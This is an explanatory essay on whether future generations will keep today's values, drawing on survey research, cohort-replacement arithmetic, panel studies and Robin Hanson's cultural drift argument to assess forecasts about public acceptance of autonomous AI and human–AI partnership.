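# Will future people share today's values, and what would that mean for partnership between humans and AI?

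## What it means for future people to share our values

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually include a forecast about people. How much authority AI systems hold in fifty years will depend partly on what they can do and partly on how much authority people are then willing to give them. Forecasters cannot ask those future people, many of whom have not been born, so they reason from people alive today.

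A common argument is that many people today distrust *autonomous AI*, meaning AI systems that pursue goals and take consequential actions without a person approving each step. If future people keep today's values, the argument goes, they will also distrust autonomous AI and continue to resist it, so AI will remain a partner that works under human direction. If values change, people may come to accept it.

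One expert in *The Essays*, a collection from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, hopes that people will keep resisting systems that threaten autonomy, dignity or social trust, even technically impressive ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects values to keep changing as they always have. In conversations that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson suggests that people might adapt to most strange futures and come to approve of them, even if they dislike those futures when described in outline. Judging between these views requires knowing what it would mean for values to stay the same, which isn't obvious.

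### Values, attitudes and sensibilities

A *value* is something that a person treats as good or important in itself or as a guide to choice, such as fairness, family loyalty or independence. An *attitude* is a view for or against a particular thing, such as a tax, a vaccine or a driverless taxi. Values hold across situations, while attitudes concern specific actions, objects or situations, according to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022). People also rank their values, and the ranking guides them when an action serves one value at the expense of another. Two people can therefore hold the same values and still disagree, because one ranks security above independence and the other does the reverse.

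A *sensibility* is what a person finds moving, disgusting, shameful, natural or uncanny, often before they have any reasons. Someone may recoil from a robot nurse and struggle to explain what is wrong with it. Attitudes depend on values, sensibilities and factual beliefs.

A change in the facts can reverse a person's attitude toward machines without changing the person's values. Suppose that a patient cares above all about sick people getting the right treatment. That concern is a reason to insist on a human doctor as long as machines misdiagnose more often than doctors do, and a reason to insist on the machine once it makes fewer mistakes.

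People respond to how well medical AI performs. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash and to choose between pairs of clinic visits whose features varied at random. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if its AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence raised the probability by 18.4 points, about as much as improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to equally good. Every visit used AI, so the experiment measured what makes medical AI more acceptable but did not test whether people would give up a human diagnosis for it.

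When people do face that choice, accuracy matters less to them than the simple case implies. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* summarises an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of participants offered a free stress diagnosis by a human clinician signed up, compared with 26% of those offered one by a computer, although both groups read identical accuracy information. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) questioned 36 patients in Germany who were awaiting hip replacements. Most preferred a human clinician with less accurate information to a more accurate AI on its own. Some had sat through a consultation in which a doctor corrected errors made by a 2024 chatbot, which may have made them wary, but the patients who never encountered the chatbot tended to have the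 same preference.

Several things could keep these patients with the doctor. Diagnosis by a machine may feel wrong to them, which would be a sensibility. They may hold another value, such as control over their own treatment. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a study by Juravle and colleagues in which telling participants that the AI was more accurate did not raise their trust in it, but letting them choose between the AI and a doctor, with a heavy nudge towards the AI, raised it sharply. Or the patients may hold another belief that accuracy figures don't address, for instance that a computer will miss whatever is unusual about them.

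Evidence can correct a mistaken belief within a few years, but resistance that comes from a sensibility may fade slowly or never. Knowing more about AI may not reduce resistance either. *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations* (2026), a study of patients' choices, found that people with higher AI literacy were not more accepting of it.

### The level of description

Whether future people will share our values has no single answer, because it depends on how broadly we describe those values. Hanson illustrates this with a song. A person who likes a particular song may accept its disappearance as long as people still like hip hop. They may accept the loss of hip hop as long as people still like music, and perhaps even the loss of music as long as people enjoy something similar that is complex and difficult and leaves room for skill and expression. The more broadly we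 describe the value, the easier it is to claim that future people share it, but the less we learn from that claim. Almost any society would have something like music, and a visitor who knew only that would not know what to expect at a concert.

Hanson told the AI researcher Katja Grace that he could find no principle for choosing where on this ladder to stop. Grace replied that people have reason to preserve whatever they value. That is a fair answer about what to protect, but people may not know which rung they value. In Lantz's paraphrase of Hanson, a person's past choices reveal their values fairly clearly for similar choices and hardly at all for remote ones. For example, someone who has only chosen between songs has never had to choose between music and whatever might replace it in the distant future.

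Claims that values will last tend to be about general human traits. Engdahl argues in *The Future of Being Human* that human nature does not change, and that the ancient Greeks would seem much like people today if we could meet them. Axios' *We will adjust to a new normal* (2017) predicts that people in 2035 will still be curious, create things, disagree with each other and want things. Both may well be right, but neither helps predict how people will treat AI, because curious people who want things might restrict AI tightly or might let it run a hospital. According to notes of a talk by Hanson in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, while laws and mission statements have changed a great deal.

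People can agree that a value is important but mean different things by it. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, report that 80 to 94% of people in more than 70 countries attach similar importance to each of Schwartz's ten values. People in most countries call equality very important, yet gender equality differs substantially between countries. When people in Brazil, India and the UK were asked for situations in which equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for women, and others of ending racism. Only Indians mentioned caste. Within each country, it was rare for more than half of the participants to give the same example. If people alive at the same time mean such different things by equality, then agreement between people in 2026 and 2126 that it is important would tell us little about whether they share the same value.

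People can describe what they value in medicine specifically, as "my own doctor examines me", or in increasingly general terms, as "a qualified human approves the diagnosis", "somebody answers for mistakes" and "patients get well". A society whose AI systems diagnose and prescribe alone would have given up human approval. It could still make somebody answer for mistakes, and its patients might get well more often than today's do. Whether that society shares present values depends on which description is used. A description is useful for forecasting if it is specific enough to rule out some division of authority between people and machines.

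### Drift, endorsed change and time

Many writers would use the term "value drift" for any change in values at a level that matters. *Value Drift*, a reference page for an online forum, applies it to changes over time, often unintended, in the values or goals of a person or an AI system. In *a model of value drift*, which summarises an economics thesis, the term covers both growth in wisdom and the erosion of values that people now hold dear. It helps to name these separately. In a narrower sense, *value drift* is change in a population's values that earlier people would not endorse even after reflection, and *endorsed change* is change that they would accept if they understood the reasons for it. Brian Tomasik makes a similar distinction in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, where he separates out the changes that an agent would approve of given its current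 goals.

The cause of a change in values doesn't determine whether earlier people would have accepted it. Hanson thinks that argument seldom changes values, and that people mostly go along as their world changes. Earlier people might still have accepted a change caused by rising wealth if someone had explained it to them.

Hanson and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagree about how much of past change would pass this test. Mowshowitz thinks that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, after a period of shock, would endorse most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson answers that such people would reject the abandonment of their gods, the loss of respect for elders and family lineage, self-indulgence, promiscuity, and putting romance ahead of family devotion. Mowshowitz replies that people worshipped Apollo for practical reasons and would stop minding the change once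 they learned that those reasons no longer held. In that case, their beliefs would have changed but not their underlying values. Hanson accepts that some old customs had practical uses, but says that most people did not hold their attitudes to marriage, children, war and death for practical reasons.

Nobody can test whether people would endorse a later era's values on reflection, and the result would depend on what counts as reflection. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines Plato arriving in the present, disoriented at first, and finding it ordinary after ten years. But in those years Plato would acquire habits, friends and a stake in how things are, as well as reasons to approve of them. If he did come to approve, he might be endorsing present values or might only have adjusted to them.

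The time span matters as much as the kind of change. Everyone who will be twenty or older in 2046 is already alive, so adult opinion can change by then only through living people changing their minds and today's children growing up. Over a few generations, nearly everyone who now has an opinion about AI will die, and the people who follow them will have grown up with thinking machines. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Tomasik quotes, says that the average person of even fifty years ago would have thought people like him hopelessly immoral.

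Thousands or millions of years from now, our descendants may not even be biologically human. Tomasik says that extrapolating the recent growth of compassion is like a small mammal, 50 million years ago, noticing that tails are getting longer and expecting the trend to continue for ever. He also allows that values might at some point reach *lock-in*, where one set becomes dominant and very hard to change. These long-run possibilities give no reason to expect people in 2046 to feel differently about AI, and twenty years of stable opinion polls would be almost no evidence about values in the year 10,000.

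Small changes in values can add up. Aaronson suggests that people would tolerate each generation changing by 1%, even though the result would eventually be very different. Taken literally, this means that 0.99ⁿ of the original values survives after *n* generations, so half are gone after 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years at 25 years each. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody can count values. But it shows how values could drift to a point the founders would have rejected, even if every generation endorsed its children's changes.

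### Three senses of partnership

"Partnership" needs to be defined as carefully as "values". Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part I* asked experts whether people's "deepening partnership with and dependence upon AI" would change being human for better or worse by 2035, but didn't specify what kind of partnership. Broadly, a *partnership* is an arrangement in which humans and AI systems share work or decisions and humans keep a meaningful say. This definition covers very different arrangements.

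In one form of partnership, AI is a supervised tool. Nearly all the participants in *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, a focus group study, wanted AI to be used only as a tool by an experienced physician. If they had a suspected serious neurological disease, all but three would choose a radiology practice that uses AI, provided physicians remained responsible for the final diagnosis.

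An AI can also be something like a colleague with delegated authority, which decides certain matters alone within limits that people set. Bracic and colleagues mention a system that US regulators have cleared to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. A technician operates the system, and it makes each diagnosis without a doctor's approval, but people still choose its task and can withdraw the clearance.

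The most demanding arrangement would make the AI a party with legal standing, able to hold rights or duties in its own name, as a company can. Hanson and Aaronson discuss the related question of accountability. Aaronson argues that when a corporation does something terrible, there are individual people to blame, and asks how the law would hold an AI to account. Hanson thinks there are many known ways to do it, and societies have yet to choose among them. An AI could be held accountable without having a full set of rights, so legal standing could come in degrees.

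Someone might welcome AI as a tool, accept delegating eye scans to it, and reject any legal standing for it. The opening inference obscures these distinctions. Its "partner under human direction" is a supervised tool, while the "acceptance" that may follow a change of values could extend only to delegation or also include legal standing.

### The gaps in the inference

The inference also makes three assumptions that need their own arguments. The first is that people who keep their values will keep their distrust of AI, but they could lose it if they learned new facts, ranked their values differently or

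ceased to feel a sensibility as strongly. The second is that any change in values will favour AI, but people might come to prize human company more than they do now. The third is that values will stay fixed while the technology arrives, but they may not. *Technomoral change* is change in moral beliefs or practices that a technology and its use bring about. For example, institutions that rely on tireless autonomous systems may come to expect constant readiness and to overvalue protection in advance (*Crisis Governance at the Joints*, 2026).

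Societies can reject a technology, as Aaronson says they did with nuclear power, genetic engineering and psychedelics. But governments and companies make most of the decisions about AI, and public attitudes are only one of the pressures on them. People's stated acceptance of a technology may also differ from their revealed acceptance, which is what their use of it shows. For example, a patient who distrusts AI may use it every week because the nearest clinic offers nothing else.

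If people in 2126 approve of AI systems with wide authority, their approval will be evidence of what they believe is good, but it will not establish that the authority is justified. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes beliefs about value from value itself, and allows that it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs even without assuming that they track an objective truth. Those beliefs could still be mistaken, whether they lead people in 2126 to accept such systems or people now to distrust them.

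## How values change as generations replace one another, and how much they have changed

A society's average opinion can change because people change their minds. It can also change when nobody does, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. This second process is called *cohort replacement*, where a *cohort* is a group of people born in the same span of years. A *period effect* changes the views of people of many ages at the same time, usually after a public event such as a war or a court ruling.

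Anyone forecasting whether people will accept autonomous AI in 2046 or 2126 has to estimate how much change will come from generational replacement and how much from period effects. Replacement is slow and fairly predictable, while a period effect can move opinion by ten points in two years and may later partly reverse.

### Separating replacement from changes of mind

Each cohort makes up some share of the adult population and has some average view. Multiplying every cohort's share by its view and adding up the results gives the population's average. Between two surveys, that average changes as follows:

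change in the average = Σ (change in share × average view) + Σ (average share × change in view)

Σ means the sum over all cohorts, and "average view" and "average share" are the midpoints between a cohort's values at the two surveys. The sum containing changes in share is the part due to replacement, and the other sum is the part due to changes in view within cohorts.

In a hypothetical country, half of adults belong to cohort A and half to cohort B at the time of a first survey. In that survey, 20% of A and 50% of B approve of letting an AI system prescribe medicine without a doctor. By the second survey, A has died out and cohort C, 80% of whom approve, has replaced it as half of the adults. Approval in B has risen to 60%.

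| Cohort | Share of adults | Approval | Points from replacement | Points from change within cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% → 0% | 20% | −10 | 0 |
| B | 50% → 50% | 50% → 60% | 0 | +5 |
| C | 0% → 50% | 80% | +40 | 0 |
| All adults | 100% | 35% → 70% | +30 | +5 |

Average approval rises by 35 points, and 30 of them come from replacement. If nobody in B had changed their mind, approval would still have reached 65%. The calculation has to assume, without interviews to confirm it, that A's approval would have stayed at 20% and that C's had been 80% all along.

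The split doesn't show what caused the change. Suppose a safe and popular prescribing system came into use while C was at school. It might explain both why C approves so strongly and why some of B came to approve, but the formula would count its effect on C as replacement and its effect on B as change within cohorts.

People's values also shift in predictable ways as they grow older, according to research that Setionago (2026) describes in *How your personal values change as you age*. If people simply became less adventurous with age, every survey would find the young keener on novelty than the old, but society's average would stay the same because each generation would change in the same way as it aged. A gap between young and old in a single survey, including one about AI, may therefore be a sign that society will change, or it may only reflect the ages of the people who answered.

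### The speed limit on replacement

Replacement is slow because people live a long time. If adult life lasts about 60 years and cohorts are of equal size, one sixtieth of adults die each year and the same number of new adults take their place. The average view then moves each year by one sixtieth of the gap between the new adults' views and those of the people they replace. A gap of 60 points, like the one between A and C, moves the average by one point a year. Replacing half of all adults takes 30 years, which gives the 30-point change in the example.

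Even if every new adult approved of something that every adult who died had opposed, replacement would raise approval by only 1.7 percentage points a year. If opinion changes faster than that, living people must be changing their minds, unless migration is unusually heavy. Real populations are more complicated, since cohorts differ in size and birth rates affect which families new adults come from, but the limit is a good first check on any forecast.

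For example, suppose that 30% of adults now accept some use of autonomous AI, and that new adults are always 30 percentage points more accepting than the people they replace. Replacement alone would add half a point a year, so acceptance would reach 40% in 2046. For a majority to accept it by then, many of today's adults would also have to change their minds.

Most opinions change slowly enough that generational replacement could explain the whole change. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, measured the trend in 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults, had tracked for at least ten years. The median attitude moved by 0.24 percentage points a year, and a 14-point gap between adults entering the population and those leaving it would be enough to produce that. To find out whether replacement does explain the change, researchers have to interview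 the same people several times.

### Do adults change their minds?

Panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, show that people often change their answers. A changed answer may reflect a lasting change of mind, a passing mood or a mistake in filling in the form. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) set out two models that might explain these changes in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*.

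In the *active updating* model, people adjust their last answer in response to what has happened since. Each adjusted answer becomes the starting point for the next, so changes last. In the *settled dispositions* model, people have a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way, formed before the survey began. Events can change their answers for a while, but the answers drift back toward that tendency.

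Three interviews are enough to compare the models. Suppose that someone disagrees with a statement in 2006 and agrees with it in 2008. If they have updated, they will probably agree again in 2010, and their answer from 2006 adds nothing to the prediction. If their disposition is settled, one of the two answers was a wobble, and there is no telling which, so both are equally good clues. Kiley and Vaisey combine the possibilities in one equation:

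E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

The left side is the expected answer at the third interview, and y₁ and y₂ are the first two answers. The constant α adjusts for the general level of answers, and β measures how well past answers predict the third. The weight φ shows how much the second answer matters relative to the first. It equals 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as people update.

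One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been temporary fluctuations, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given their new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The 18 extra people, under 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change. Yet φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the items in the study.

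Kiley and Vaisey ran this test on 183 attitudes and behaviours in GSS panels from 2006 to 2014. They found no sign of updating on 75 of them. φ was only a little above 0.5 on most of the others, and no more than 5% of people appeared to make a lasting change on any item.

A year later, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, by the same researchers (Vaisey and Kiley 2021), compared the models in a different way. It treated each question in each of the three panels as a separate case, which gave 536 cases, and checked which model better fitted the whole pattern of answers. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of cases and the active updating model in 16%, with no clear difference in the rest. Of the questions that appeared in all three panels, 69 fitted the settled dispositions model better every time. Only three fitted the active updating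 model better every time, and these were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because people who buy a gun usually keep it, so their answers should change and stay changed.

These panels lasted only four years each, so they could easily miss slow change. "Settled" also means settled before the first interview, and a 60-year-old's views may have changed during the four decades of adult life before that.

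The 2020 method has another weakness that matters more for AI. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, their relative positions stay the same, so the shift appears in the constant α and φ doesn't change, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. They found only weak updating on marijuana legalisation and concluded that replacement had driven most of the recent change in opinion about it. But in Rosenfeld's figures, support for legalisation grew about as fast from 1988 to 2016 as support for same-sex marriage. When opinion is evenly split, that rate is about 1.7 percentage points a year, which is the most that replacement could produce even if every new adult were in favour and every departing adult against. The real gap between cohorts was surely smaller, so many adults must have changed their minds. If they moved roughly together, the method would have missed most of that change.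 A technology that everyone encounters in the same few years could shift opinion in the same way.

Longer panels find more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six panel studies from five countries, some of which had followed people for decades. He fitted a model in which each person starts from their own position and can then move steadily in their own direction, as someone might after becoming a parent or retiring. This was the best of three models on 297 of 428 measures, while a model of settled dispositions was best on 112. Lersch concluded that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, though he did not directly measure which events changed them.

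*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, found that people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, on average. Someone who kept moving in one direction at that pace would need about 70 years to shift by half a standard deviation, which is longer than most adult lives.

Edelmann and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how much people change rather than whether they change, because with enough people and enough years, some change will show up on almost any item. They set aside random fluctuation and divided the remaining variation in answers into lasting differences between people and steady change within people during the survey. Across 609 items from seven surveys, change within people accounted for a median of 9.4% of this remaining variation and never more than 26%. Unlike φ,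 this measure picks up a trend that everyone shares, as long as the trend is gradual.

Change within people mattered most for questions about things that had changed, such as confidence in particular leaders or a person's own finances. It mattered least for religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties. Attitudes to AI could resemble either group. The answer to "Do you trust AI systems?" depends partly on the systems, which improve every few months, and people may revise it as they would revise their confidence in leaders after a change of government. When asked "Should a machine ever decide who gets a kidney?", people may draw on convictions they formed much earlier.

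Age makes some difference, though less than the idea of formative years suggests. Kiley and Vaisey found some updating on 108 items, and 22 of these showed a consistent difference between younger and older adults. Younger people updated more on 14 of the 22, and on some of those, including whether people can generally be trusted, there was no sign of updating after 30. Older people updated more on the other eight. One of these was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people may not think about seriously until the question arises in their own family. The same could be true of whether a machine should care for an ageing parent.

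### Same-sex marriage as the fast exception

In 1988, 11.6% of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and in 2016, 59.2% did. Rosenfeld puts the trend at 1.76 percentage points a year, slightly above the theoretical limit for change through generational replacement alone and about seven times as fast as the median attitude changed. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, likewise conclude that opinion moved too quickly for generational replacement alone to explain the change.

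The GSS has a longer record of a related question, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) estimates how much of this rise came from cohort replacement. It uses a regression to measure how approval varied with birth year and survey year. The contribution of replacement is the birth-year effect multiplied by the change in average birth year, and the contribution of change within cohorts is the survey-year effect multiplied by the number of years.

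| Period | Points from replacement | Points from change within cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +4.8 | −4.6 |
| 1991–2002 | +4.9 | +9.6 |
| 2002–2018 | +8.2 | +21.0 |

These are estimates from fitted lines, so they don't add up exactly to the observed rise. Replacement raised approval throughout, by between a quarter and half a point a year. In the 1970s and 1980s the average hardly moved, because people within each cohort were becoming less accepting, which offset the effect of replacement. Anyone who looked only at the average in 1990 would have missed the growing difference between generations.

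Then the direction within cohorts reversed. In 1991, 77.4% of Americans in the GSS said gay sex was always wrong, and in 1993 66.1% did. Replacement changes about 3% of adults in two years, so it could not have produced a fall of 11 points. Rosenfeld found that generations with average ages of about 20, 40 and 60 all started to become more accepting at around the same time, which is the pattern expected from a period effect. Ageing can't explain the change, because each generation had previously been becoming less accepting as it aged.

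Rosenfeld suggests two causes. The first is that Bill Clinton spoke up for gay people in his 1992 presidential campaign, after decades of hostility from national leaders. The second is that gay people were coming out to those around them. In 1985, 22.6% of Americans said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance, and by 2008, 67.0% did. In Rosenfeld's model, a person with such a friend or acquaintance has a 53% predicted chance of supporting same-sex marriage, compared with 35% for an otherwise similar person without one. Part of this difference may arise because people prefer to come out to friends they expect to be sympathetic. Rosenfeld controlled for politics, region, generation and other predictors of support, but the surveys interviewed different people each time, so they cannot show whether people knew someone gay before they supported same-sex marriage.

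Panel data confirm that individuals changed their views on gay rights. Kiley and Vaisey found active updating on all six GSS questions about the subject, which they attribute to the prominence of the issue and to political leaders changing their positions while the panels were running.

It is less clear how far people's values changed. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe a public debate that moved from religion and morality to civil rights and equal treatment. Someone who had always believed in equal treatment might have come to see marriage as a case of it, changing their attitude but not their underlying value. But far more people also came to say that gay sex was not wrong at all, which is a moral judgement and not only a view about legal rights. Probably some values changed and some existing values were applied differently, but we can't tell from the surveys how much each contributed.

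According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 65% by May 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 55% to 37% in about four years, while Democrats' views stayed the same. Some of the Republican drop could come from supporters leaving the party, but independents also became less supportive, and generational replacement would be raising overall support. This suggests a period effect, meaning that living people changed their minds. They could change them back, whereas the opinions of a cohort that has died return only if later cohorts form them again.

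If AI becomes a prominent political issue on which party leaders take sides, attitudes could change much faster than generational replacement allows, and in either direction, so even twenty years of rising acceptance would not guarantee that it kept rising.

### How much has changed?

Over the past half century, most of the American attitudes that surveys track have changed little. Among the 483 attitudes Rosenfeld studied, the median difference between the first and last measurement was 5.4 percentage points, over periods that averaged 25 years. For example, support for legal abortion for a poor woman who cannot afford more children fell from 48.9% in 1972 to 43.9% in 2016. A few attitudes changed almost completely. In 1972, more than 40% of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey recount that thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey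 dropped the question.

These figures probably make values look steadier than they are. Surveys cover only what their designers already see as an issue. The GSS did not ask about same-sex marriage until 1988, and pollsters in 1972 were not asking about friendship with chatbots. Small average changes can also hide opposite movements that cancel out, as they did on same-sex relationships before 1991. Finally, fifty years is less than one adult lifetime, so many adults from 1972 were still in the surveyed population decades later.

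Comparing societies gives some idea of which values last longer. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 judgements they found, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Pacific islands of Chuuk, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

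The societies ranged from small bands of foragers to large farming populations. If people approve of these behaviours under such different conditions, they will probably still approve of them in 2126. But the study compares places and does not follow any society through time, and the ethnographers did not report on every behaviour in every society. The study also does not show how societies rank the rules when two conflict. A clan may expect an official to give his nephew a job, while a civil service would sack the official for doing so, yet both may approve of helping relatives and of fairness.

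The rules also don't specify who they apply to. People may all agree on helping their group and still disagree about whether foreigners, animals or machines belong to it. Two societies could follow all seven rules while one treats AI systems as property and the other treats them as members who own property. Curry and his colleagues found agreement at an abstract level, high on the ladder of description from Hanson's song example, but disputes over AI will mostly be about more specific questions.

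*Worldwide Divergence of Values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that more specific values had become less alike across 76 countries by 2022. It used the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their values since 1981. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world. But countries in the same region tended to become more similar to one another.

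Whether future people will share today's values may therefore depend on the country, even among people living in the same year. Divergence does not mean that values changed everywhere, because a gap between two countries can widen when one changes and the other does not. The survey also covers only four decades, and many countries joined late. Still, the finding counts against the common assumption that all countries are moving towards the values of the richest ones and are just at different stages. Anyone using American or British polls to forecast attitudes to AI in Pakistan or Nigeria would need some other reason to think the forecast applies there.

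### Whether people can judge for themselves

People who have lived through several decades may be able to say how much values have changed, and most of them say that values have got worse. *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) reports that people in at least 60 countries have said in surveys that morality is declining, and that people have been saying so for at least 70 years.

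If people were right that behaviour has got worse, their reports of how those around them behave should have worsened over the same decades, but these hardly changed. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) also notes experimental evidence that cooperation between strangers in the United States has increased. Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the belief in decline in two ways. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones, which makes the past look better than it was.

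That is good evidence against a general collapse in everyday decency, but it doesn't show that values stayed the same, because people judge their neighbours by the standards of their own time. In the 1960s, American pollsters were still asking whether white people had a right to keep Black people out of their neighbourhoods. Someone who said yes could have sincerely described their neighbours as kind and fair. Their grandchild might be horrified by that answer but describe their own neighbours the same way, using different standards.

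Yakura and colleagues tried to bring people closer to an earlier time using Talkie, a language model trained only on English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and legal cases published before 1930. Talkie's builders tried to keep information about later events out of its training text, because a modern model can still reveal such information when told to pretend that it is 1930.

The researchers recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned them to talk to Talkie or to GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants asked their model a few questions and then played a guessing game. They saw the beginning of a sentence, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household, and had to predict whether the model would call what it described good, bad or neither, and why. They had up to three attempts at each sentence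 and saw their score after each one. The median session took 22 minutes.

Before and after their conversations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. At the start, both groups thought people a century ago valued these traits more than people do now. After talking to Talkie, participants lowered their average rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66, and the decline they had perceived disappeared. Their rating of people today did not change significantly. In the group that talked to GPT-5.5, the rating of people 100 years ago fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The share of participants saying that morality mattered less now than a century ago fell from 61% to 41% in the Talkie group and from 54% to 50% in the GPT-5.5 group.

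A few rounds of a guessing game were enough to dispel, at least temporarily, a belief that people in dozens of countries have held for generations. People's impressions of how moral the past was must rest on very little evidence, and their impressions of the future can hardly rest on more, since nobody has observed it. Polls about whether our descendants will share our values are therefore weak evidence of whether they will.

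The experiment is much weaker evidence of what people in 1930 were like. Yakura and colleagues do not claim that Talkie's answers represent what the population believed at the time, and its training text comes from people whose writing was published. Talkie is also smaller and less capable than GPT-5.5, so its age was not the only difference between the two conversations. The researchers collected the second set of ratings right after the session, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts a week.

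Participants also rated something different from what they had discussed. They guessed how people had judged contested matters, such as wives going out to work, and then rated how much people had valued kindness and honesty. A participant who found that people in 1930 disapproved of working wives may have marked the whole era down, recording a disagreement about women's work as a lack of kindness. Someone in 2126 who reads what people now write about AI could misjudge them in the same way.

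## How competition and birth rates move values without anyone choosing

When cohort replacement changes a society's average view, the new adults' views depend partly on who had children. If people who hold a value have larger families than people who don't, and their children tend to keep it, the value spreads even if nobody changes their mind. A value can also spread because the groups that hold it get rich, win wars or attract imitators. Farming replaced foraging across most of the world, and stricter social hierarchies spread with it, though nobody decided that either should happen.

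If attitudes to AI spread this way, forecasters would have to consider which groups will grow as well as which arguments will persuade people.

### How cultural selection works

*Cultural selection* is natural selection acting on practices and norms that people copy from one another. It requires that groups differ in their practices, that people learn those practices from parents or neighbours, and that the practices affect how fast a group grows or how often outsiders imitate it.

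Suppose one of two neighbouring villages expects every family to put grain into a common store. When famine comes, most people in that village survive, while many in the other starve or leave. The survivors' children grow up with the custom and the sense of duty that goes with it. Some outsiders copy it too, and nobody in either village needs to understand why it spread.

Some practices are easier than others for one person to change. In the podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson gives the example of paperwork. If a company lets employees write a document however they like, one of them can try something new and colleagues can copy it. If the company makes everyone use the same method, only competition with other companies can test that rule. Hanson thinks legal and moral norms resemble the company rule because people don't let each other opt out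 of them. Selection can act on such norms only when whole societies differ in them.

Hanson also argues that selection between groups matters more than selection within them. More of today's species descend from fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rivers, than from large continuous ones, and industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones. When Ivan asked how big the difference between habitats was, Hanson called it substantial but gave no figure. Both comparisons are analogies, and neither measures how selection acts on moral norms.

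### Hanson's cultural drift argument

*Cultural drift* is Hanson's term for norms that change without enough competition between cultures to remove harmful ones. He sets out the argument in *Our Big Oops*, roughly as follows:

1. Selection keeps norms healthy only if there are many different cultures, if bad norms cost a culture dearly, and if norms and living conditions change slowly enough for selection to keep up.
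2. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. Nation-building merged them into a few hundred, and the world's elites now share a single culture.
3. War, famine and disease used to destroy cultures with bad norms. Cultures now hardly ever die, so the main pressure left is the difference in their birth rates, which takes centuries to have its effect.
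4. The world's population once doubled about every thousand years, but its economy now doubles in less than twenty. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.
5. Shared norms have therefore probably been drifting in harmful directions for a long time.

"Harmful" here means *maladaptive*, in that a culture with such norms tends to shrink or disappear. Hanson exempts technology and business methods, which individuals and firms can easily vary and which he thinks are improving faster than ever.

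His main example is falling fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to gradually stop because fewer people will have ideas. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years. There were about 280,000 Amish in 2013. If they kept doubling at that rate, they would reach today's world population of roughly eight billion after about 15 doublings, or 300 years.

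*Worldwide Divergence of Values* found that values in 76 countries had grown further apart, which is evidence against Hanson's claim that variety has collapsed. Hanson could answer that he means variety among elites, whereas the surveys sampled the general public. But if ordinary people in different countries still live by different norms, selection has more variety to act on than he suggests.

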